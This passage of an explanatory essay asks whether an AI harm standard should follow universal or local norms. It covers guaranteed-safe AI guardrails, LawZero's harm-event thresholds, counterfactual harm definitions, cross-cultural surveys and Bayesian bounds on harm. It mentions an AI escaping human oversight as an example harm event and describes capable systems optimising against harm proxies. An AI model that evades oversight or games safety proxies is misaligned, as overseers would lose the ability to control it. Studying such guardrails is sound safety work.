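# Should the harm standard for AI follow universal norms or local ones?

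## What is a harm standard, and where do social norms enter it?

A harm standard is the rule that sets which outcomes count as harm, to whom, compared with what, and how probable they must be before an AI safety system blocks an action. Some proposals for controlling powerful AI need such a rule because they rely on prediction. One program forecasts the effects of an AI's proposed action, and a check stops the action if harm looks too likely. Even if the forecasts are very good, someone still has to decide what counts as harm.

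Almost anyone would call a poisoning harmful, but people disagree much more about whether a blasphemous joke, a loan at interest or a badly chosen gift harms anyone. An AI system with users in a hundred countries will encounter all of these cases. Its developers can hold it to one standard everywhere or let the standard vary with the people and places involved.

### The guardrail and its specification

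*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the general scheme guaranteed-safe AI and divided it into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, including uncertainty. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the AI against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a quantitative guarantee, which is at best a formal proof and more often an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Under the paper's definition, the specification should also encode society's criteria for risk, ideally settled through "collective deliberation".

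A guardrail applies this scheme to each action while the AI is running. Suppose an AI agent that handles a pharmacy's orders proposes to replace one drug with another, and the pharmacy tolerates a 1% chance that the switch seriously injures a patient. The world model contains two theories. The first, with a 90% probability, is that the drugs are interchangeable and the chance of serious injury is 0.1%. The second, with a 10% probability, is that the new drug reacts badly with a common medicine and the chance is 20%. The weighted average is about 2.1%, so the guardrail blocks the order. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes a more cautious method, which searches for a plausible theory that is pessimistic about the action and treats its estimate as a ceiling. Here, that ceiling could be 20%. The specification,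 rather than either estimate, determines whether a day of nausea counts as a serious injury.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of writing a specification by how much safety each would give if it worked:

| Level | What serves as the specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A pool of human judges, who go by intuition and preference |
| 2 | A text in natural language, which a black-box AI interprets |
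| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited, tractable properties |
| 4 | Formal logic at the top, with neural components that tie human concepts to physical states |
| 5 | Rules that AI composes from parts, all of which humans audit |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety properties |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in every context |

Cultural disagreement barely affects level 3, where a typical rule keeps a robot from colliding with things. It matters a great deal at level 2, where the meaning of harm depends partly on the people who write the text and partly on how the model interprets it, and the model's interpretation is hard to inspect. Level 7 rests on the assumption that what humans want forms one consistent set, which is roughly the point in dispute.

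The hard case in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out badly depends on countless facts about the user's life, so the world model has to be very detailed. Developers could require only that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. Even if they solved both problems, people would still dispute whether anyone was harmed in some edge cases. An easily measured proxy for harm helps up to a point, but a proxy that tracks harm well in ordinary situations can stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it.

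For specifications in natural language, Bengio suggests a distribution over formal interpretations, in which the system assigns a probability to each possible reading of the text and uses all of them in its calculations. This seems a good way to handle vagueness, but disagreement is harder. If two communities have precise but different ideas of harm, the system needs a rule for how much weight to give each, unless more evidence would bring the two together.

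### LawZero's harm event and its thresholds

Bengio's own version of the scheme is the Scientist AI, a system that predicts and explains but has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed using it as a guardrail on other AI systems. It would compute the probability of various harms from a candidate action and allow or block the action "based on our risk tolerances". The decision would therefore depend on whom "our" refers to.

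In July 2026 LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, released a formal safety case for the design. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) gives the plain-language account, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the mathematics. The designer begins by fixing a harm event, H, a yes-or-no statement that some designated harmful outcome has occurred. H can be in ordinary language. For each query, the predictor then estimates the probability of H twice, once on the supposition that the system releases its answer and once on the supposition that it withholds it. The guardrail takes the difference in log-odds, where logit *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*):

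Δ = logit P(H | answer released) − logit P(H | answer withheld)

The system withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold α. Because Δ is measured in log-odds, it reflects relative change. An answer that raises the probability of H from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 has a Δ of about 0.69, and so does one that raises it from 1 in a million to 2 in a million, or from 50% to 67%. The threshold therefore limits the factor by which a single answer may multiply the odds of harm, but not the absolute risk. An answer that doesn't change the risk will pass, even if the situation is already dangerous.

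A second threshold, A_safe, applies to the whole deployment. It limits how much the guarded system's answers, taken together, may raise the log-odds of H above those of a system that never answers. The design needs both thresholds because answers that each pass the α check can still add up to an effect that exceeds A_safe. Bengio and colleagues list staying under A_safe as a separate condition that a developer must check or assume.

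The paper calls the choice of H a "normative decision" that humans should make, and it leaves open whether designers have found the right event. It adds that a definition of harm that could withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. The predictor can't simply read H off its training data, because contested moral claims appear there as communication acts, which record only that somebody said something. The choice of A_safe is also normative. Lowering it reduces the risk that the designer tolerates, but it usually also enlarges the set of predictors that count as dangerous, which can weaken the proof's assurance that training will avoid them.

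Their sample harm events are large. The system has escaped human oversight, or has concentrated resources in a single actor beyond a set limit, or a mental-health chatbot has severely harmed some number N of previously healthy users. Size matters because the proof deals with harms that require many coordinated misjudgments. For example, a harm might require an error at each of a hundred critical turns of conversation with each of a hundred users. If one predictor in a hundred would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction of predictors that made all of them would be 10^−20,000. A single piece of tactless advice takes only one error, and the proof doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes. A developer could still write a small, culture-bound harm into H, and the guardrail would run, but the theorem would offer little assurance about that harm.

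### Compared with what?

Designers who agree on which outcomes are bad still need a baseline to compare them with. The most widely accepted philosophical definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, holds that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned this definition into a statistical measure. Their motivating example compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom then recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments leave 80% of patients alive, but doctors prefer Treatment 1.

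The measure subtracts the utility a patient actually had from the utility she would have had under some default action, counts negative results as zero, and averages over the possibilities. With "no treatment" as the default, treatment 1 harms nobody, since everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because it kills 20% and half of those would have recovered without it.

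Richens and colleagues argue that no single default, including "do nothing", suits every case. If clinical guidelines require a doctor to give treatment 1, but the doctor does nothing and the patient dies, the natural comparison is with treatment 1, and the doctor's inaction has a positive expected harm. If a passing stranger with no duty of care does nothing, the natural comparison is with doing nothing, so the harm is zero. The patient and the disease are the same in both cases, so the difference in harm comes from a social fact about who has a duty to treat the patient.

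*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a different baseline. It says an action harms a person if it causes an outcome that is worse for her than an available alternative would have produced and that also falls below a default utility, the level she could reasonably expect. The paper's clearest example is a customer who leaves no tip. In the United States, a waiter's income depends on tips, so the default is the utility of receiving one, and the customer harms the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the default is the utility of not receiving one, so the customer harms no one. The causal structure is the same in both cases, and the utilities can be too, but local custom sets a different default.

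A custom between just two people can affect what counts as harm. Someone who considers giving a friend golf clubs but keeps them has only failed to benefit the friend. But if the giver is a professional golfer and the friend is a caddy who has received new clubs at the start of every past season, keeping them starts to look like harm. Beckers and colleagues treat disputes over euthanasia in the same way, as disagreements about the proper default, and they consider this flexibility a strength of the definition. The definition shows exactly where the two sides disagree, but it doesn't settle the dispute because Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default.

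The two teams agree that the baseline comes from outside the mathematics, but disagree about whether it should be a default action or a default utility. Beckers and colleagues object that a default action can miss real injuries. If the default is to follow the guidelines, a doctor who follows them and triggers a rare allergic reaction has harmed nobody. Richens and colleagues answer that the question in that case is about the drug, so the right comparison is with no treatment. They object in turn that a default utility labels every state below some line as bad, when a lottery winner who loses half the jackpot to a thief has been harmed but is still rich. The choice of default also affects the numbers. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern reanalyse the two treatments with a different default, comparing all three options with one another, and find that treatment 1 harms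 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. More recent work also takes the baseline from outside the mathematics. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) measures the harm an AI expects from a decision against a baseline decision, which is an input to the formula.

This matters for guardrails. The draft definition of harm in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* follows the default-utility approach, with the "normal" utility in a given context as the default. LawZero's comparison with withholding looks more neutral because the alternative is always silence, but it assumes that silence is the cautious option. Bengio and colleagues say that settings where abstention carries its own risk need separate analysis, and that an agent taking actions needs a conservative default action. For a medical assistant, the examples of the doctor and the stranger suggest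 two different defaults. H can also contain a second baseline. If H reads "the waiter gets less than he is due", using silence as the comparison does not settle whether he is due a tip.

### A clock, through five choices

A harm judgment, then, combines decisions about which outcomes are injuries, whose injuries count, what baseline applies, how severe the injury must be, and what probability is acceptable. Each decision can depend on norms, as an everyday case that also appears in a benchmark for AI systems shows. A user in Manchester asks a chatbot what to give a colleague's father for his seventieth birthday, and the chatbot drafts the reply "a mantel clock". The father might live in Leeds or in Taipei. In Mandarin, the phrase for giving a clock, *sòng zhōng*, sounds the same as a phrase for attending a dying relative, and many Chinese speakers take the gift as a bad omen or an insult.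 Assume that the world model includes this information and correctly predicts how the father would react in either city.

The clock neither injures the recipient nor costs them money, so if H covers only bodily injury and financial loss, its probability stays near zero in both cities. If H also includes distress, the gift to Taipei may count as harm, and if it includes insult or loss of face, the gift probably does. An older relative might also count the bad luck itself as harm. A predictor would have no grounds for forecasting the bad luck, though it could forecast the relative's belief in it.

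The father is the obvious person to count, but the colleague also has to smooth things over, and the user may lose a friend's goodwill. Adding these losses together can hide how they are distributed, a problem Beckers and colleagues discuss for policies in general. One unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 looks quite different if all 1,000 belong to one identifiable group. A chatbot that recommends clocks to everybody places most of the offence on one community, and a total over all users doesn't show this.

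With silence as the baseline, a lot depends on what the user would have done unaided. Recommending a clock does no extra damage if the user had already decided to give one, but it does if the user would otherwise have bought tea. A default-utility baseline depends on what a man turning seventy may expect from a well-wisher, which is a matter of etiquette. Sending nothing also falls short of that baseline where custom requires a present, but it harms no one where nobody expects one.

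*Quantifying Harm* defines the amount of harm as the gap between the person's actual utility and either the default or the utility of the alternative outcome, whichever is lower. Suppose the default is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an ordinary present is also worth 0.7 to either father. If the clock is worth 0.7 in Leeds and 0.4 in Taipei, the harm is zero in Leeds and 0.3 in Taipei. H allows only yes or no, however, so the designer has to choose a threshold. The clock in Taipei counts as harm if the threshold is 0.2, but not if it is 0.5.

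Suppose the harm standard counts the insult of giving a clock as a harm, and H reads "the gift seriously insults its recipient". If the chatbot has no information about the father, releasing the answer might raise the probability of H from 1% to 3%, a Δ of about 1.1 (all figures here are invented). If the context shows that he lives in Taipei, the rise might be from 1% to 40%, a Δ of about 4.2. An α of 2 allows the first answer and blocks the second. People also differ over how much risk is tolerable, and usually want a far lower limit for catastrophes than for insulting gifts. The wording of H matters again at the level of the whole deployment. Among millions of gifts, at least one will offend its recipient whether or not the chatbot answers, so if H reads "at least one recipient feels insulted", its probability would not increase and A_safe would block nothing. The designer would instead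 have to choose a number or rate of insulted recipients to use in H.

### Three candidate standards

A *shared core* limits H to what nearly all societies condemn or international human-rights law prohibits, and applies the same list everywhere. Local customs still matter as facts. If the core forbids causing severe distress, the world model has to include what distresses people in Taipei, so a universal rule can yield different advice in different cities. An ordinary social slight would presumably fall outside the core, so the guardrail would allow the clock.

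A *population distribution* keeps the spread of judgments across groups and applies a rule to it. Suppose 60% of one group and 2% of another group of equal size call the gift of a clock harmful. A rule that blocks whatever a majority of the combined population condemns would allow the gift, since only 31% of that population condemns it. A rule that blocks whatever a majority of any single group condemns would block it.

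A *local standard* applies the law or norms of the place concerned. Under the norms described above, an AI following this standard would advise against the clock in Taipei but not in Leeds. The standard also needs a way to determine which place is concerned, because in this case the user is in Manchester and the father may be in another country.

Each standard depends on a *reference population*, the people whose judgments define harm for the system. A shared core draws on nearly all of humanity, or on the states that drafted and ratified the treaties. A population distribution draws on whichever groups the designers sample, in whatever proportions. A local standard draws on the people of one place, or on those who make its laws.

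## How far do societies agree about what is harmful?

How far societies agree about harm limits the size of any shared core and determines where a local standard would make a difference. Researchers have measured this agreement using old ethnographies, invented stories, driverless-car dilemmas and ratings of unpleasant social-media posts. People in very different societies endorse many of the same broad rules, but they disagree when researchers ask about particular cases or make them choose between conflicting rules.

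### Shared rules in sixty societies

The best evidence of agreement comes from anthropologists' records. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested a theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, repaying favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting other people's property. The study used 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from a stratified random sample of 60 societies in a large ethnographic archive. Two of the researchers coded every paragraph for whether people treated any of the seven behaviours as good or bad, and a third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, checked the relevant paragraphs.

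Of 962 such observations, 961 were positive. The exception was one ethnographer's report that the Chuuk of Micronesia admired people who stole openly, because doing so showed that others' aggression didn't intimidate them. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk recorded approval of respecting property.

Coverage was patchier than that count suggests. Respect for property appeared in 54 of the 60 societies and helping relatives in 47, but fair division of disputed goods appeared in only nine. Much of this variation is probably due to thin records, since societies with more paragraphs in the archive also showed more of the seven values. The coding was biased towards approval, because the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as positive. That could inflate the positive count, but it couldn't make the coders miss a passage in which people condemned helping relatives,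 and they found none.

These seven rules are of limited use to someone writing a harm event, because none of them forbids injuring people and some even approve of it. The codebook counts revenge as a form of reciprocity, and going to war in the group's defence as a form of helping it. Its ban on theft covers theft from one's own group "at least". In a comment published with Curry and colleagues' paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom suggested that hitting may be closer to the core of morality than bravery or property, since anyone who punches a stranger in the face will be held to account in any community. Bloom offers this as an intuition, though he adds that the youngest babies psychologists can test already treat physical attacks as wrong.

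Property also shows how societies can agree on a principle but disagree about cases. Curry and colleagues noticed that societies varied considerably in who could own what, and that some allowed people to own each other. A society that allows slavery would see helping a slave escape as a violation of the owner's property, while one that forbids it would see the slaveholder as the wrongdoer. Both could sincerely endorse the rule "respect other people's property". Curry and colleagues acknowledge that narrower categories would have turned up in fewer societies. Their rule of group loyalty conceals even more disagreement, because it includes adopting local conventions, whatever they are.

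The archive also couldn't show how strongly people held each value, or which value took priority when two conflicted. The researchers had the impression that some societies put family above the group and others did the reverse. A developer who wrote H as "someone's property rights are violated" might therefore get approval almost everywhere but still have to make nearly all the real decisions.

### Blame and trade-offs

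For *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (2016), Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues told short stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small communities of foragers, herders or gardeners, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine. In the stories, a character struck someone, poisoned a village well, took another person's bag or broke a food taboo. The researchers varied whether he acted on purpose or by accident, and whether he had a motive. Listeners rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect his reputation.

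Across the whole sample, the odds of a judgment one step harsher on a five-point scale were about five times as high when the person acted with an intention or motive. The effect was largest in the two Western communities, and it was not statistically significant among the Himba of Namibia or the people of Yasawa in Fiji. In several societies, intention made little or no difference even to judgments of poisoning a well, which participants overall rated as the worst of the four acts for its victims. People in all ten societies were more lenient towards someone who hit another person in self-defence, or to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes greatly reduced the blame in Los Angeles but not in Yasawa.

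Each society had only about 32 participants, so the figures for any single society are imprecise. The finding also matters less to a guardrail than it might seem, because H describes an outcome, and a poisoned well is the same outcome whether or not anyone intended it. It would be a problem, though, if a developer used people's verdicts on wrongdoing to measure harm, because those verdicts combine injury with blame in proportions that differ between societies.

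People also disagree about how to distribute unavoidable harm. For *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) built a website where visitors chose whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. They gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The dilemmas varied nine features, including the age, sex, number and social status of the potential victims. Worldwide, visitors strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The chance of sparing a young character was 49 percentage points higher than the chance of sparing an old one.

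The team then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by their nine preferences and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America and some places with French influence, including France. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where people also showed a weaker preference for humans over pets. The respondents were self-selected, so they don't represent their countries, but the clusters broadly match cultural groupings that researchers had drawn from other surveys. Respondents could all agree that death is a harm, but they differed over how much each person's death should count, which a harm standard also has to settle.

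Studies of the trolley problem, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several, also show both agreement and disagreement. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* tested three versions of the problem in 42 countries and found that every country ranked the three sacrifices in the same order of acceptability, but that acceptance was lower in Eastern countries than in Western ones. A study in 45 countries gave broadly similar results. In terms of an AI guardrail, these populations agree on how to rank the actions but disagree about where to set the threshold for allowing them.

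### How countries rank harmful content

Few cross-cultural studies measure views of harm itself. One that does is *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed 1,696 Facebook users, about 200 from each of eight countries. Each participant judged a random half of 66 types of harmful post, from clickbait to child exploitation imagery. For each type, they said how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook, which funded the research, should spend to remove it immediately. The researchers rescaled each person's amounts to a common range, averaged the two answers, and ranked the 66 types for each country.

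No two countries produced the same ranking. The correlation between pairs of rankings ran from 0.63, for Egypt and Vietnam, to 0.89, for India and the Philippines. The median ranks for some broad categories show where the differences lie (1 is the most severe type of content and 66 the least):

| Category | US | Brazil | India | Philippines | Egypt | Turkey | Indonesia | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
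| Vulnerable groups, such as children | 5.5 | 9 | 13 | 9 | 18.5 | 9 | 16 | 18 |
| Mass-scale harm, such as terrorism | 27 | 19 | 20 | 18 | 15 | 42 | 25 | 23 |
| Violence | 23 | 27 | 43 | 46 | 43 | 41 | 42 | 40 |
| Sexual content | 32 | 39.5 | 30.5 | 32 | 21.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 43.5 |
| Regulated goods, such as drugs | 42 | 46.5 | 31 | 35.5 | 48.5 | 31.5 | 25 | 23 |
| Platform abuse and spam | 59.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 61.5 | 61.5 | 56.5 | 56.5 |

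Countries agreed most about the types at the top and bottom of the list and least about those in the middle, where the sale of marijuana divided them most. This pattern arises partly because a type can rank near the top or bottom overall only if most countries put it there. But some types do rank near the top, so a shared core of norms could include them.

Even so, there are disputes within the broad categories, as there were within the rule about property. Harm to vulnerable groups ranked first or second among the categories in every country, but the rank of posts that sexualise minors differed by as much as 45 places between countries. For 18 of the 66 types, the gap between the highest and lowest rank was at least half the list.

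Severity estimates also depended on how the researchers asked the question. In the United States, child exploitation imagery came out almost 15 times as severe as clickbait when severity was measured in sums of money, but the ratio was only 1.88 when the same participants rated how upsetting each post was on a five-point scale. Someone who sets the severity threshold in H from five-point ratings could badly underestimate the gap between a nuisance and a grave harm.

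### Countries and the people inside them

A national ranking averages the views of people who may disagree with each other. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) asked 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight cultural regions to rate how offensive social-media comments were, from 0 to 4. The average rating was 1.19 in the Arab region and 1.13 in Latin America, but 0.80 in Oceania and in the region that includes China. The differences were statistically significant for 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. Yet region accounted for 0.7% of the variance in ratings and country for 2.9%, while differences between individuals accounted for 39.5%.

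Even a small share of variance between countries can change whether a majority finds a comment offensive. Country and region together account for 3.6% of the variance, which means that national averages typically differ from the overall average by about 0.3 of the spread between individuals. Suppose one country is that much stricter than the overall average and another is that much less strict, and that strictness follows a bell curve in each. If a comment offends anyone whose strictness is more than 0.2 of the spread above the overall average, 54% of people in the first country will call it offensive, compared with 31% in the second. A majority rule would block the comment in the first country and allow it in the second, even though most of the disagreement is between people in the same country.

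There are two other reasons to treat the 2.9% as a low estimate. All the participants were fluent in English and rated English comments, which probably made the national samples more alike. The figure also measures only differences in how strict countries are on average, so it misses disagreement between countries that are equally strict about different things. Jiang and colleagues found plenty of this kind of disagreement after rescaling each person's answers to remove differences in overall strictness. However, some of the individual variation may come from people using the scale differently.

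People within one country can disagree widely about what is safe. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 raters in the United States across age and ethnic groups and removed 19 for careless work. The remaining 104 each judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Raters answered 16 questions about matters such as dangerous content, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" counted as a rating of unsafe. Just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

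Some ethnic groups agreed among themselves more than others, but which group agreed most depended on the statistic. Latine raters agreed most by a standard measure of reliability, and white raters by the share who chose the most popular answer. In-house safety specialists had also labelled the conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority view in 34% of cases. In 30% the specialist said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% the reverse. So even within one country, about a third of the verdicts changed when a company's experts replaced ordinary Americans. These conversations were deliberately provocative, so the rate for ordinary chat might be much lower.

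### Is every moral wrong a harm?

Some of these differences may arise because people mean different things by harm. *Culture and morality* summarises three moral codes distinguished by the anthropologist Richard Shweder, which concern the rights of individuals, their duties to the community, and sacred order and purity. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt later divided these into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. On both accounts, a person can condemn somebody for eating a forbidden food without thinking that it hurts anyone.

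Kurt Gray, also a psychologist, disagrees. His theory of dyadic morality holds that people judge an act immoral when they perceive an agent harming a vulnerable victim. On this theory, people who condemn the eater do see a victim, perhaps the eater himself, his family or his soul. In a comment on Curry and colleagues, Bloom cites Gray and two co-authors for the view that sexual morality, too, ultimately reflects intuitions about harm, including self-harm. Bloom himself thinks much of sexual morality is an accidental product of disgust, which evolved for other purposes.

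Several results favour the view that some moral concerns are separate from harm. In Barrett and colleagues' stories, intention multiplied the odds of a harsher judgment by 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but only by 1.5 for the food taboo, which suggests that people judge taboos differently. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms. Participants distinguished inconsiderate behaviour from vulgar behaviour. The Templeton Foundation's *We're getting more tolerant* gives laughing out loud in a library as an example of the first and kissing in a job interview as an example of the second. Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) reports that societies that emphasise tradition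 and group loyalty were stricter about vulgar behaviour, even when it harms nobody.

Davani and colleagues found that differences in how much people care about harm to others and about purity each helped explain why regions rated comments differently. The effect of caring about harm was about five times as large as the effect of caring about purity. The researchers tested the two concerns separately, so the effects may overlap.

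A defender of Gray can reply that the researchers decided which acts were harmless, and that the participants may not have agreed. Ratings alone can't easily rule that out. On balance, the evidence seems to favour separate concerns, though care may be the most important.

The two sides would define H differently. Followers of Shweder or Haidt would say that an H covering only injury, loss and distress omits things that many societies take very seriously. They could add separate events for desecration, disloyalty and disrespect, or else they would have to admit that the guardrail enforces one moral code out of several. A follower of Gray could keep the single event "somebody is harmed", but would have to decide whether the victim must be real. Counting perceived victims would expand H to include nearly everything that anybody condemns, while counting only demonstrable injuries would exclude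 much of what people sincerely regard as harm.

The dispute also affects how developers should interpret surveys. If Gray is right, people asked "Is this harmful?" may be reporting moral disapproval of any kind. Developers would be safer asking who gets hurt and how.

### Facts, values and circumstances

A better world model can help with some of these disagreements. Barrett and colleagues mention societies in which people blame much sickness and death on other people's envy, acting through witchcraft. Two communities might agree completely that killing a child is a terrible harm but disagree about whether an envious neighbour has done it, which is a factual question to which medical evidence is relevant. Jiang and colleagues give an example closer to a chatbot's work. Someone who doesn't know what anorexia does to the body may see only a thin person in a post that depicts it. A predictor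 with accurate medical information can correct for this.

The Moral Machine is a clear example of a disagreement about values. The website left no uncertainty about who would die under each option or how old they were. More information about the crash couldn't have resolved the disagreement between the Eastern and Southern clusters, because they differed over how much a young life should count against an old one. Eriksson and colleagues found a milder disagreement of this kind about manners. People across the 90 societies largely agreed about which behaviours are vulgar and which are inconsiderate, but the societies differed in how much weight they gave to each concern. Those that stress individual rights were more permissive overall, but stricter about inconsiderate behaviour.

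Ratings can also differ because the harm itself differs. The University of Michigan's *More harm perceived globally regarding online harassment* describes a study of several countries, which found that people who have little trust in others, or who feel unsafe in their neighbourhood, perceive more harm from online harassment. Some of them may be right about their own situation, since an online threat is more dangerous where someone is likely to carry it out. In that case, two people with the same values and general beliefs could rate the same message differently.

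We can't tell from a survey score which of these explanations applies. Jiang and colleagues say they have no evidence about why any country ranked a type of content as it did, and they warn against using cultural stereotypes to explain the rankings. The explanation matters a great deal for a guardrail, because differences in belief or circumstances belong in the world model, where evidence can change them, while differences in values belong in the harm standard.

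### Agreement and justification

Even if a survey found a norm on which practically everyone agreed, developers would still need a reason to adopt it. Awad and colleagues found that visitors to the Moral Machine preferred, on the whole, to spare executives over homeless people, an effect that was weaker than the preference for sparing the young, but clear. When they divided respondents by age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, no division reversed any of the nine preferences, including the one for people of higher status. Yet hardly anybody would conclude from this agreement that a homeless person's death is a smaller harm.

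Official bodies sometimes overrule popular preferences. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving declared that cars must not distinguish between potential victims by personal features such as age. This contradicts the preference for sparing the young, one of the three strongest in the Moral Machine data. Awad and colleagues advise policymakers to know what the public thinks, partly because people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose choices they find repugnant, but they don't tell policymakers to obey public opinion. Jiang and colleagues write more bluntly that "a value being accepted does not make it right".

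Explaining why people agree on a norm may not justify it. If Curry and colleagues are correct, people in all 60 societies approve of loyalty, revenge and respect for property because these help groups cooperate. But that would not justify the norms to the people harmed by the cooperation, such as the enemy in a war that the group considers just, or the slave whom everyone else agrees to treat as property.

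## Can more evidence show whose idea of harm is right?

Evidence settles many disputes about what an action will do. If it could also settle what counts as harm, a good enough predictor would eventually find the right answer, and developers wouldn't have to choose between a shared core, a population distribution and a local standard. We can test this idea using the mathematics behind the cautious guardrail, which gives the conditions under which more data leads a system to the truth.

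### The bound from a cautious theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines how a guardrail can put an upper limit on the true probability of harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. It starts with a committee of wise people, each with a theory that fits the available data, and one unknown member is right. Averaging the members' predictions of harm may outvote the one who is right, but the true probability can't exceed the highest prediction. Because real theories aren't equally plausible, the method also weights each one by its posterior, which is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gave to the data.

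In the pharmacy example, the guardrail began with odds of 9 to 1 that the new drug seriously injures 0.1% of patients rather than 20%. If 20 patients take the drug and none is seriously injured, the odds rise to about 765 to 1, because that result is about 85 times as probable if the rate is 0.1% as it is if the rate is 20%.

Proposition 3.1 in the paper generalises this. It assumes that the observations are independent draws from one source, that the theories form a countable list with no duplicates, and that the true theory starts with a probability above zero. The posterior of the true theory then tends to 1, and from some point on it is the most probable theory on the list. The reason is that each observation changes the log-odds of the true theory τ* against a rival τ by an average of

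D_KL(τ* ‖ τ),

the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the rival's predictions depart from the true ones. It is positive if the two theories predict different observations and zero if they predict the same ones.

Proposition 3.3 turns this into a limit on harm. For a proposed action *x*, the guardrail finds the theory with the largest value of

P(τ | data) × P(H | *x*, τ, data)

and uses that theory's harm probability as its bound. With enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than the bound. The proof is short. Once the true theory is the most probable, the chosen theory can't have a higher posterior. Its product is at least as large, however, so its harm probability must be at least as high. The proposition doesn't say how much data is enough.

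Assuming independent observations is unrealistic for an agent, because its actions affect what it sees next. Proposition 4.5 drops that assumption. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction *c* of the total for itself and all theories ranked above it. The bound is the highest harm probability among the theories it keeps. If *c* is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, the bound holds at all times and for all actions with a probability of at least 1 − δ, because the true theory's posterior has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior. If the true theory's prior is 10%, its posterior has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below 0.5%, so setting *c* just under 0.005 makes the bound hold with a probability of at least 95%.

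A stricter guardrail makes the agent less useful. Bengio and colleagues simulated an agent that chose among ten actions in a game that ended in an explosion if the reward went too high. With a very small *c*, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With *c* close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. They list excessive caution as an open problem, because some simple theories that fit even an enormous dataset might treat harmless actions as harmful.

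### Is the true theory on the list?

All these results require the true theory to have some prior probability. The paper gives an example of what can happen when it has none. A system considers only two theories of a coin, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time, but the coin is actually fair. The system never settles on either theory, and it becomes nearly certain of each one infinitely often.

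*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned forum post, argues that this requirement is circular, because to check that the list contains an adequate theory of the world, developers would already need the assurance about the world model that the guarantee was supposed to provide. Bengio and colleagues point out that even if the true theory is missing, the posterior still concentrates on whichever available theories come closest to predicting the observations, so the post goes too far in claiming that nothing survives. But a theory can predict observations well and still be wrong about harm, so this concentration doesn't restore the bound.

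LawZero responds by making the list of candidate theories enormous. In its 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues allow any causal model that someone could write in natural language, mathematics or code. That seems reasonable for physics or medicine. For harm, it helps only if there is a true theory to include and it predicts something its rivals don't. The second condition is explicit in the earlier paper, where the true interpretation ranks first only "when different theories predict different observations".

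### Two theories that differ only about harm

The paper doesn't apply that condition to moral disagreement, but the consequence follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke about a prophet to put on a public web page. Two theories agree about everything anyone could observe: who will read the joke, what they will say, how upset they will be, and that there is a 90% chance of some believers taking it as an insult. On the lenient theory, an insult to a sacred figure isn't a harm, so the probability of H is 0. On the strict theory it is a harm, so the probability is 0.9. The system starts with a 70% probability for the lenient theory and 30% for the strict one. After any amount of data D,

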